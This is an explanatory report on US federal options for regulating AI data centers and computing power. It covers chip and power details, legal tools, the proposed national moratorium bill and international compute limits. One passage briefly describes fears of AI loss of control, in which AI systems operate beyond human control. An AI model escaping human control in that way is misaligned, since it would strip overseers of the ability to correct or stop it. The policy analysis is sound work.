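# Federal regulation of AI data centers in the United States and its bearing on an international AI agreement

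## AI data centers, the dispute over them, and the idea of an international limit

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings housing computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. For years data centers were a matter for zoning boards and utility planners, but by 2026 they had become a national issue. President Trump's administration wants companies to build them faster, while many residents, state officials and members of Congress want to slow or stop construction. Some researchers who fear advanced AI itself want governments, above all those of the United States and China, to agree to limit the computing power behind it. Together, these disputes raise the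 questions of what the federal government can and should do about construction at home, and whether American limits would make an international agreement easier or harder to reach.

### What an AI data center contains

Ordinary data centers have long run email, banking systems and online shops. They mostly use general-purpose processors, whereas AI data centers use graphics processing units (GPUs) and other specialized chips that perform many calculations at once, as FOX 29's *What exactly is an AI data center?* (2026) explains. A single GPU costs between $25,000 and $40,000, according to Fortune (2026).

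Technicians mount the chips close together in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall, so the chips can exchange data quickly. One standard rack from Nvidia, the leading chip designer, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times the load of a rack in a conventional data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. The liquid passes the heat to water, and chillers or evaporative towers release the heat outdoors. Evaporative towers use less electricity than air-cooled chillers but much more water.

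AI data centers usually get their power from the local utility. Some developers contract with a particular power plant, and others build their own on site, most often fueled by natural gas. Nearly all data centers have diesel generators for backup. Stargate Abilene, a Texas complex that serves the AI company OpenAI, began with on-site gas generation and plans to draw more from the grid later. Epoch AI estimates the complex's cost at $32 billion and its construction time at about two years.

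### Why size is stated in megawatts

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. One megawatt from a plant that runs continuously supplies roughly 400 to 600 homes, according to Wiseman (2026), writing for Penn State's Center for Energy Law and Policy. Floor area is a poor measure of an AI site's computing capacity, because one rack may draw ten times as much power as another. Chip counts are better, but companies often keep them private and chips differ in speed. A developer must secure power before any chip can run, and outsiders can estimate a site's power from permits and from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

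A data center's power can be measured as IT power, which covers only the computing hardware, or as total facility power, which adds cooling and other overhead. In late November 2026, the 96 sites in Epoch AI's public dataset had 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of total facility power. New York City's peak demand, by comparison, is 11 GW. The largest site, Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, had 1,037 MW of IT power. Microsoft plans one of about 2,263 MW in Wisconsin for 2028. These figures are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Megawatts are also only a rough guide to computing power. Colossus 2 in Memphis has less IT power than New Carlisle, at 946 MW, but its newer mix of hardware gives it the computing power of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual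 unit of comparison, compared with about 820,000 for New Carlisle.

Data centers of every kind used 4.7 percent of U.S. electricity in 2024. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt 2026), a study for the Congressional Research Service, cites an Energy Department projection that their share will reach between 9.5 and 15.3 percent by 2030. It also cites reasons for doubt, including Goldman Sachs's expectation that only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two would open on time.

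### Computing power and what models can do

In AI, "compute" means computing power. People measure it in chips, in operations per second, or in the total operations used to train a model. That total is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. By the end of 2025, the largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts.

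A developer trains a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections when it makes mistakes. The initial stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Inference is running the trained model each time somebody asks it a question or gives it a task. Training and inference use the same kinds of chips, so a limit on data centers would restrict everyday AI services as well as the training of new models.

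More compute lets developers train larger models on more data, which improves performance across a wide range of tasks. The compute used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. More compute can also improve results when a model is in use, since "reasoning" models give better answers by working through intermediate steps first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. At that pace, matching today's performance in two years would take between a quarter and a thirty-sixth of the compute. A limit on compute would therefore have to keep falling to hold capability steady.

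### Who can stop a project

Three levels of government can block a data center or set conditions on it. Local governments decide through zoning whether and where a company may build, within the powers their state allows. State utility commissions regulate the rates and terms on which utilities supply the site, and state environmental agencies issue many of the air and water permits, often under federally delegated authority. Federal agencies enforce national pollution and wildlife law and control building on federal land, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. Lawson and colleagues explain that state and local offices typically issue the permits for a site's own energy equipment.

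Two legal terms recur in the dispute, "moratorium" and "preemption." A moratorium is a temporary halt to building or permitting that ends on a set date or when some condition is met. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, and by March 2026 legislators in at least 11 states had introduced bills for statewide ones, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower one's. West Virginia has already preempted its towns' and counties' control over the location of data centers that the state certifies as "high impact." Congress could likewise preempt state laws. It could also set a federal "floor," which lets states be stricter, or a "ceiling," which does not.

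### Local harms and the danger of AI

People who want to restrict AI data centers have two different motives. One is the harm a site may do to its neighbors and to other electricity customers through higher bills, heavy water use, noise and air pollution. The other is fear of the AI systems that developers will create there.

The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. Lawson and colleagues describe research by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory which found that electricity prices generally fell from 2019 to 2025 in the states where data center demand grew most. This is probably because utilities spread fixed costs over more sales, which works only while there is spare capacity. In PJM, a mid-Atlantic and Midwestern grid region, data centers appear to have contributed to price increases in 2025 and 2026. One modeling study estimated that average national electricity costs could rise by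 6 to 29 percent.

The other harms depend mostly on where a data center is located. Data centers directly used 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, far less than the 36.5 trillion that Epoch AI gives for American agriculture, but a single large site can still strain a dry county's water supply. Data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, have about 4,000 diesel generators. Noise near the servers can reach 90 decibels, which is loud enough to damage hearing, but Wiseman found few if any peer-reviewed studies of how data center noise affects people nearby.

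People who fear AI itself worry about misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on how industry and governments could pace AI development to keep it under human control. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for diplomacy on AI safety, discussed the essay in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* and argued for cooperation between the United States and China.

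The two motives call for different remedies. A company can resolve most of its neighbors' complaints by building its own power plant, recycling its water and muffling its generators, all without changing the models it trains. Capping training compute, meanwhile, would do little for people who live near a data center. Politicians nonetheless combine the two motives. When Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed a national moratorium, Sanders spoke of human survival and Ocasio-Cortez of utility bills, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*.

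The combination widens support for a halt but makes that support hard to interpret. *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (American Journal News, 2026) cites an ABC News poll in which 66 percent of Americans opposed building more data centers in the country and 72 percent opposed them in their own community. POLITICO polling found electricity prices and blackouts among the leading worries. Neither result measures how many of these people would want a limit on AI if their bills stayed flat.

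### Why an international limit would start with compute

To restrain AI together, governments need something they can count and check. Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and send across borders. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest early version of the argument for regulating chips. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power in one place. Governments can deny a buyer chips far more easily than ideas. Regulators can measure computing power and write rules in numbers, and very few companies can make the chips.

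*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, lists the bottlenecks in chip production: the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest circuits, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of total AI compute, according to Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for AI research. Inspectors tracking new chips from the factory would have only a few factories to monitor.

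Sastry and colleagues also warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy, expose trade secrets or concentrate power, and that some dangerous systems may need little compute. The proposed international agreements still rely largely on controlling hardware. Because so much of that hardware is in the United States, such an agreement would have to apply to data centers in Texas, Ohio and Virginia, including some in places where residents are already fighting over proposed new ones.

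### From the permitting order to the 2026 elections

Lawson and colleagues are the source for the federal and state actions in this outline, except where an entry names another.

- On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for data centers.
- On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to begin writing rules for connecting "large loads," customers big enough to need their own study, to the transmission grid.
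- In November 2025 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offered governments a draft text with limits stated in FLOP.
- On March 4, 2026, Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise by technology companies to pay the full cost of their power.
- On March 25, 2026, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented their moratorium bill, whose House version followed in June, as Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reported.
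- On June 18, 2026, FERC told the regional grid operators under its authority to show that their rules deal properly with large loads or to propose new ones.
- On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, a pause of up to one year in state environmental permits.
- On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered a pause until officials had audited the projects waiting to join the state's grid.
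- By mid-September 2026 the House had passed a bill that makes state regulators consider charging data centers for the electricity costs they cause, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026).
- On November 3, 2026, voters gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January 2027, with Trump still in the White House.

Democratic majorities are at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries of New York is due to become speaker of the House. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, which matters because states control many of the permits data centers need.

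Two weeks after the vote, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until the new Congress sits, remained firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino, *Daily on Energy*, 2026). Trump can veto any bill the new majorities pass, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. Even a united Democratic party would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

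### Five positions

Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez and their allies would halt data center construction until Congress passes AI safeguards and protections for nearby communities. The Trump administration and much of the industry would build faster and reduce the power of states and localities to obstruct projects. A middle group would let projects go ahead if their owners pay the full cost of the electricity they use and report the projects' effects. Others would leave the decision to states and communities, and the AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* asks Congress to reject any federal law that would take that decision from them. Proposed international agreements would limit computing power itself, under rules that other countries accept and inspectors can check.

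Views do not divide strictly along party lines. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, opposes a moratorium, arguing that it would help China take the lead in AI.

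## What the federal government could use to restrict AI computing power

Congress has never passed a law to limit AI computing power in the United States. To slow data center construction, a president would have to use existing laws on air pollution, wetlands, wartime supply and foreign threats, each of which applies to only part of a data center. Congress could pass a more direct law. The table compares the main tools, starting with those that already exist.

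| Tool | Who acts | Trigger | Speed | Can a later president undo it? | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act permits | State agencies, under federal oversight | Turbines or generators with large emissions | Up to a year for a major permit | For future permits, through new rules and enforcement | On-site power |
| Environmental review and wetlands permits | The federal agency involved; the Army Corps of Engineers | Federal land, money or permits | Months to years | Yes for pending projects; harder after approval | Sites |
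| Defense Production Act reports | President, Commerce Department | A national defense purpose | 90 days in 2023 | Yes, by order | Information on clusters and training runs |
| Defense Production Act allocation | President | A finding that a material is scarce and essential to defense | Days to weeks | Yes, by order | Who gets chips |
| Emergency economic powers | President | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Same day | Yes, by order | Imported chips and power equipment |
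| Refusal of land and loans | Federal departments | A developer's request for support | Same day | Yes, by order | Sites and power |
| Construction halt (new law) | Congress | Enactment | At once | No, only Congress can repeal it | Sites |
| License (new law) | Congress, then an agency | A cluster or training run above a threshold | A year or more to write rules | Not the law, but officials could approve every request | Clusters or training runs |
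| Tradable cap (new law) | Congress, then an agency | Possession of chips above a minimum | Slow, because it needs a chip register first | Not the law, but perhaps the yearly total | Total chips |
| Compute tax (new law) | Congress, Internal Revenue Service | Purchase or use of computing | Next tax year | No | The cost of chips or power |
| Chip register (new law) | Congress, then an agency | Sale or possession of a listed chip | Months for new chips, longer for old ones | Not the law, but enforcement could lapse | Information on chips |

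### Air permits for turbines and generators

The Clean Air Act applies to a data center's power equipment. Where the air meets national standards, a developer needs a permit before starting to build a plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, or 100 tons for some kinds of power plant. The developer must install the best available pollution controls and use modeling to show that the area will still meet the standards. Where the air does not meet the standards, the thresholds are lower and the developer must also secure emission cuts elsewhere. The state agency must decide within a year of receiving a complete application.

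The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can intervene when a state is too lenient. In 2004 the Supreme Court upheld EPA orders that had stopped an Alaskan zinc mine from building a diesel generator. The state had approved the generator, but the EPA considered its pollution controls too weak.

A president could tell the EPA to use its authority over air permits more often. But an agency has little ground to refuse a permit to a developer that installs the required controls, and no ground to refuse one because of what the developer's chips will compute. Developers can also buy electricity from the grid, or agree to run their generators for fewer hours to stay below the emissions thresholds. Strict air permitting would mostly delay sites that start on their own gas plants, as Stargate Abilene did.

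The government could also gather information under the Clean Air Act. In 2023 eight members of Congress urged the EPA to use section 114 of the act to make cryptocurrency mines disclose data, according to Offutt and Zhu (2026), analysts at the Congressional Research Service. They also describe the Clean Cloud Act of 2025, a Senate bill that would let the EPA and the Energy Information Administration collect data on data centers' annual electricity use.

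### Environmental review and wetlands permits

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major decisions, such as leasing land, lending money or granting a permit. A data center on private land with private financing needs this study only if it requires a federal approval, such as the Army Corps of Engineers' permit to fill protected wetlands or streams. The Supreme Court narrowed the definition of protected wetlands in 2023, and developers can often redraw a site plan to avoid the wetlands that are still protected.

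Environmental review delays projects more often than it blocks them. The National Environmental Policy Act governs only procedure, as the Supreme Court repeated in 2025, so once an agency has done the required study, it may approve a project even if the study finds environmental harm. The Army Corps of Engineers can refuse a wetlands permit, but only for reasons such as harm to the water or because a less damaging layout exists.

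A bipartisan Senate bill would shorten the delay. Its negotiators presented the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on September 30, 2026. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists its deadlines: one year for a short environmental assessment, two years for a full impact statement, and 150 days for opponents to sue. The bill would also limit later administrations' ability to reverse or block approved projects. Saxena's *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States* (2026) reports that it cleared a procedural vote in the Senate on November 9. If it becomes law, a future president who wants fewer data centers will have little power over sites the current administration has approved.

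### The 2023 reporting order

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president direct parts of private industry for national defense. President Biden applied it to AI in an executive order of October 30, 2023. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies (Federal Register, 2023).

Developers of the most powerful models had to report any training under way or planned and the results of their safety tests. They also had to say who held the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and how they protected them from theft. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own definitions, these thresholds applied:

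- for a model, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training;
- for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations;
- for a cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, in a single data center with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

A cluster at the cluster threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would take just under 12 days at full speed to reach the model threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so the training would take perhaps a month. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the precision common in training, so the cluster threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about eight times that.

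A company could have avoided the cluster threshold by spreading its chips over several sites. It would still have had to report the model, because the training threshold counted operations wherever they took place.

The legal basis was open to dispute. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, criticized Biden for using a defense law in an order that also addressed discrimination by algorithms and job losses. The order's reporting section was more closely connected to defense, since the safety tests it named covered biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities.

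President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Another president could restore its reporting requirements just as quickly. The government would then learn where large computing clusters are and what models companies plan to train, but it would gain no power to block either.

### Directing the supply of chips

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept federal defense contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. It also gives the president some control over how a material reaches the civilian market. Before using this control, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization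 Act of 2026* (2026).

A president might be able to make those findings for AI chips and direct the chips to military projects before commercial data centers. This would change who gets the chips, but it is a poor basis for leaving them unused, because the findings depend on the military needing more chips than it can get.

The Defense Production Act also does not let a president seize a data center. Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The remaining powers need regular renewal, and they lapsed from October to November 2025. Most were due to expire again on September 30, 2026, but CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that the administration was still invoking the act in late October to spend $150 million on fuel production.

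Congress may narrow Title I further. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The bill would also end any control over the civilian distribution of a material after one year, with a possible 180-day extension (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

### Emergency economic powers

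The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad block or prohibit transactions the same day, faster than any permit process. The power covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, so an American company that runs its own chips in Ohio for American customers falls largely outside it.

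Biden's 2023 order stayed within that limit, using the Defense Production Act for domestic developers and IEEPA only for foreign customers who rented American cloud computing to train large models.

Data centers depend on foreign equipment. On August 26, 2026, Trump declared an emergency over foreign-made equipment for the electric grid. His order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the energy secretary block purchases and installations that involve suppliers controlled by certain foreign governments and that pose a security risk. The equipment includes transformers, turbines and backup generators used in substations and power stations. The order applies even to purchases under existing contracts, and the Energy Department has until December 24 to publish rules. The order is meant to secure the grid, but a later president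 could use a similar one to make power equipment scarcer. According to Project Finance's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, the administration is considering a comparable ban on Chinese equipment inside data centers.

A ban on imported AI chips would have a much larger effect, since most of them come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), because IEEPA gives the president no power to tax. A president therefore cannot use IEEPA to put a charge on imported chips. But the ruling left in place the statute's power to "prevent or prohibit" imports, so a president may still be able to ban chip imports under IEEPA.

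Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 may be a stronger legal basis than IEEPA. It lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security, after a Commerce Department investigation that can last 270 days. The Court contrasted its broad wording with IEEPA's. The president would still need a finding that the imports themselves threaten national security, which is awkward to argue if the real worry is what American companies do with the chips.

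### Land, loans and tax benefits

The government can also withhold help from developers that don't meet its conditions. In January 2025, Biden attached conditions to leases for AI data centers on federal land. Developers would have had to evaluate their models, give the government access for national security uses, and report their sources of investment, according to PolicyRisk's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*. They would also have had to buy a share of their most advanced chips from American factories or help qualify such chips for use. Trump has since opened federal land to developers on easier terms.

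Federal money works the same way. According to the AI Now Institute, Trump's permitting order of July 2025 told the commerce secretary to start an initiative to provide financial support for qualifying projects. A successor could end that initiative on the first day in office, but only Congress can take away tax benefits it has written into law. A company with its own land and capital can do without a federal lease or loan, so withholding them would mostly affect developers who want federal sites or need help financing power plants.

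### A construction halt, a license or a chip register

A new statute would need a basis in the Constitution. According to a September 2026 Congressional Research Service report, as summarized by Legis1, a news service that covers Congress, Congress can regulate interstate commerce and lower courts have widely held that this includes the internet, but no court has ruled on data centers specifically. Analysts also told Davidson (2026), a reporter at E&E News, that the extent of federal authority is untested. The doubt is probably small for a law confined to large commercial clusters, since their owners sell computing across the country.

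The simplest design is a construction halt, which Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have already proposed in a bill. It could take effect on the day of enactment, before any agency had written a rule, but it would not reduce the computing power already running. Legis1 also describes narrower bills that would require data centers to get their electricity from off-grid sources or their water from somewhere other than the local utility. Another bill, H.R. 8488, would require developers to disclose information before building an AI data center, according to the Congressional Record.

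A licensing system would let officials judge each project separately. It would require a company to apply before connecting more than a set number of chips or starting a training run above a set size. An agency would examine the company's security and its plans for testing the model, then approve the request, refuse it or attach conditions. For example, the agency could approve a cluster for weather forecasting and refuse one of the same size whose owner had no plan to prevent theft of the model.

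In Senate testimony in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency to license the most capable AI models. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 comes close to a license, because it would forbid developers to release models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless they took part in an Energy Department testing program. The bill applies to models, and a license for computing clusters is still mainly a proposal.

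Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If clusters of 100,000 chips or more require a license, a company can build two of 90,000 and link them. The law would have to count connected sites under common ownership as one cluster, and officials would need to lower the threshold over time.

A chip register would help them do both. The maker or importer would record each advanced chip at its first sale, and owners would report every later sale, move or scrapping. Sastry and colleagues proposed an international register of this kind in 2024. Bills in Congress have dealt more with exported chips. The Chip Security Act of 2025, for example, would require a way to check their location. New chips would be easy to register at the factory, but registering the millions already in use would require declarations from their owners and inspections to confirm those declarations.

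### How a national cap would work

Under a cap with tradable allowances, the government sets a national total and companies buy and sell shares of it. Congress used this method in a 2020 law that requires the EPA to issue yearly allowances for hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, and to reduce the total by 85 percent by 2036. For computing power, the method has only been proposed.

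Suppose Congress caps the country's AI computing power at the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips, and three firms hold all the allowances. Firm A has 5 million allowances and uses them all. Firm B has 3 million but runs only 2.4 million chips. Firm C has 2 million, all in use, and wants to build a site with another million chips.

Firm C first buys Firm B's 600,000 spare allowances. It then buys the other 400,000 from Firm A, which can sell them only if it switches off the same number of chips. If Firm A's oldest chips each earn $3,000 a year and Firm C expects each new chip to earn $5,000, both firms gain from any yearly price per allowance between those figures. Firm C gets its site, and the national total stays at 10 million. The next year, the government cuts every firm's holding by 10 percent.

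| Allowances (millions) | At the start | After the trade | After a 10 percent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.14 |
| Firm B | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.16 |
| Firm C | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.70 |
| National total | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.00 |

The scheme works only if Firm A stops using the 400,000 chips. Inspectors would have to confirm that the firm had scrapped them, sold them abroad or disconnected them, so the government would need a register of chips before it could impose a cap.

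If Congress set the cap in megawatts, Firm C could still add computing power by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1,160 H100s per megawatt, and New Carlisle has about 790. Upgrading from New Carlisle's efficiency to Colossus 2's would increase computing power by 47 percent under the same cap.

Trading also allows any company that can pay to gather computing power for a single enormous training run, and concentrating it this way may make it more dangerous. Greenhouse gas trading does not have this drawback, because a ton of a refrigerant does the same damage to the climate whoever releases it. A government worried about the largest models would need a limit on individual training runs as well as the national cap.

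The first distribution of allowances would be contentious. Giving companies free allowances in proportion to the chips they already have would reward those that built fastest, and they could refuse to sell allowances to new competitors. An auction would not give allowances away, but it would favor the bidders with the most cash.

### A tax on computing

A tax would raise the price of computing and let companies decide how much to buy. Congress could tax each chip sold, each hour of use or electricity. Bills in the current Congress would tax data centers' electricity use, according to Legis1, and others would remove tax benefits from AI data centers that do not meet environmental conditions or lack a binding agreement with their community. A tax on computing itself is still a proposal.

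An electricity tax would have to be very high to slow construction. The New Carlisle data center uses about 1.26 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, or about 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year if run constantly. A tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $550 a year for each one, a small fraction of a GPU's purchase price. A company that expects large profits from a new model would probably pay it. A tax on the chip itself could be much higher, but nobody knows how much a given rate would reduce purchases. A cap fixes the quantity but leaves the price uncertain, so it suits an international promise to stay below a set limit better than a tax does.

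Courts might treat a yearly tax on owning chips as a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. A tax on the sale or use of chips would be legally safer.

### Could a president halt the buildout alone?

The strongest argument that a president could restrict AI computing power depends on imports. In a single day, a president could deny data centers federal land and loans, tell the EPA to contest every lenient turbine permit, and ban imports of AI chips under IEEPA. Builders could still finish and wire their data centers, but they would soon run short of chips.

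Such a ban might last for some time even if it were unlawful. Trump's emergency tariffs began in early 2025, and importers paid them until the Supreme Court's ruling in February 2026. A chip ban could stay in force for a similar period while lawsuits proceeded, or a judge could suspend it within weeks.

It seems doubtful that an import ban under IEEPA would survive in court. The president would have to name a threat that came mainly from abroad, and the danger that worries advocates of a halt comes largely from American laboratories. Three of the six justices in the majority that rejected the tariffs also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before a president takes a measure of vast economic importance. They wrote that the doctrine applies to emergency statutes too. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough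 to decide the case. A ban would have better support in the text than the tariffs did, because IEEPA mentions prohibiting imports and never mentions tariffs. But no president has used that power to stop the growth of a whole domestic industry.

An order to stop work on private building sites would have an even weaker legal basis. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. No existing statute authorizes a president to close construction sites because of the AI systems that companies will run there.

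A president acting alone could therefore slow the buildout, perhaps sharply for some months, but could not impose a lasting national halt. Companies would also know that the next president could lift all of these measures with a signature. Biden's reporting order, for example, was in force for less time than it takes to build the Stargate Abilene data center.

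## Halt construction until Congress passes AI safeguards

A president acting alone could not impose a lasting halt, so supporters are asking Congress for one. Sanders called for a national moratorium on December 16, 2025, and was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to Davidson's *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (2025). Three months later he and Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would stop work on AI data centers nationwide from the day it became law until Congress had enacted a list of protections.

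### The case for a halt

The main argument for a halt is that a company can build a very large data center in about two years, while Congress has hardly begun to regulate AI. Lacalle, an economist who opposes the halt, writes in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift* (2026) that companies' capital spending on AI will reach $690 billion to $725 billion in 2026. Companies that have spent so much will fight any rule that leaves their buildings idle, so legislators who may want strict rules have a reason to stop construction first. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the aim is to give democracy "a chance to catch up."

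A halt would also give companies a reason to help write an AI safety law, because they could build no new data centers until one passed. At present, a company that dislikes a safety bill can keep building while the bill sits in committee.

Supporters also cite warnings from the industry. The bill's opening findings are mostly statements by technology executives and scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. A legislator who takes even the low end of Hinton's range seriously has good reason to want rules before more construction.

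Some of these statements support the bill less than its sponsors suggest. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Amodei also favored trying to slow down if other countries did. A halt in the United States alone would not meet that condition. However, the bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, and Sanders has called for a treaty with China.

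Environmental groups support the bill because of data centers' effects on their surroundings. In *Congress*, a letter for supporters to send to their representatives, Food & Water Watch blames data centers for higher electricity bills, strained water supplies and a worsening climate. The group says data centers' energy demand will triple by 2028 without regulation.

A national halt, unlike a local one, would also prevent a developer rejected by one town from trying the next county, where poor towns may feel unable to refuse the tax revenue. By March 2026, more than 100 communities had enacted their own moratoriums, according to Sanders's office. In November, data center restrictions were on the ballot in 40 jurisdictions across 10 states, and voters approved nearly all of them, as MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* reported. In NBC's exit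 poll, 76 percent of voters opposed new data centers in their own communities.

These votes are weaker evidence of support for a national halt, because a person can oppose a nearby data center but accept one in another state. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), drew a similar distinction between a coalition that demands accountability from developers and one that is ready to stop construction everywhere.

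### Which sites the bill covers

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is S. 4214 in the Senate and H.R. 9442 in the House, with the same operative wording in both. It treats everything on a single site, or on adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites, as one data center if the same company or its affiliates own or operate it. A developer therefore could not avoid the moratorium by dividing a campus into small buildings under separate subsidiaries.

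A data center counts as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests:

- **AI use:** its operators use it to develop or run AI models "at scale."
- **Hardware:** its rated capacity or peak load is above 20 MW, and it can either deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid. The liquid must flow to individual components or surround the submerged equipment.

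Press summaries often misstate the hardware test. Broadband Breakfast, for example, described the bill as covering any facility above 20 MW, omitting the requirement for powerful racks or liquid cooling. The sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), includes that requirement but replaces the 20-kilowatt figure with "high-performance server racks."

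The 20-kilowatt threshold separates conventional racks, which draw about 10 kilowatts, from Nvidia's standard AI rack, which draws more than 100. The 20-megawatt threshold is low compared with the largest AI sites. At New Carlisle's efficiency, and with typical overhead for cooling, 20 megawatts would run roughly 12,000 H100 chips. Biden's 2023 reporting order applied only to clusters of about 100,000 or more.

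The hardware test does not mention AI, so it would also cover some unrelated sites, such as a liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting that draws more than 20 MW, or a cryptocurrency mine of that size that submerges its machines in liquid.

The AI-use test is vaguer because the bill does not define "at scale" or tell an agency to define it. The Energy Department would need a working definition to carry out its duties under the bill, but companies could challenge that definition in court.

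### What would have to stop

From the date of enactment, the construction or upgrading of new or existing AI data centers could not "commence or proceed." Because of the word "proceed," the halt would also apply to work already under way, even if it was nearly finished. Existing data centers could keep running with the equipment they had.

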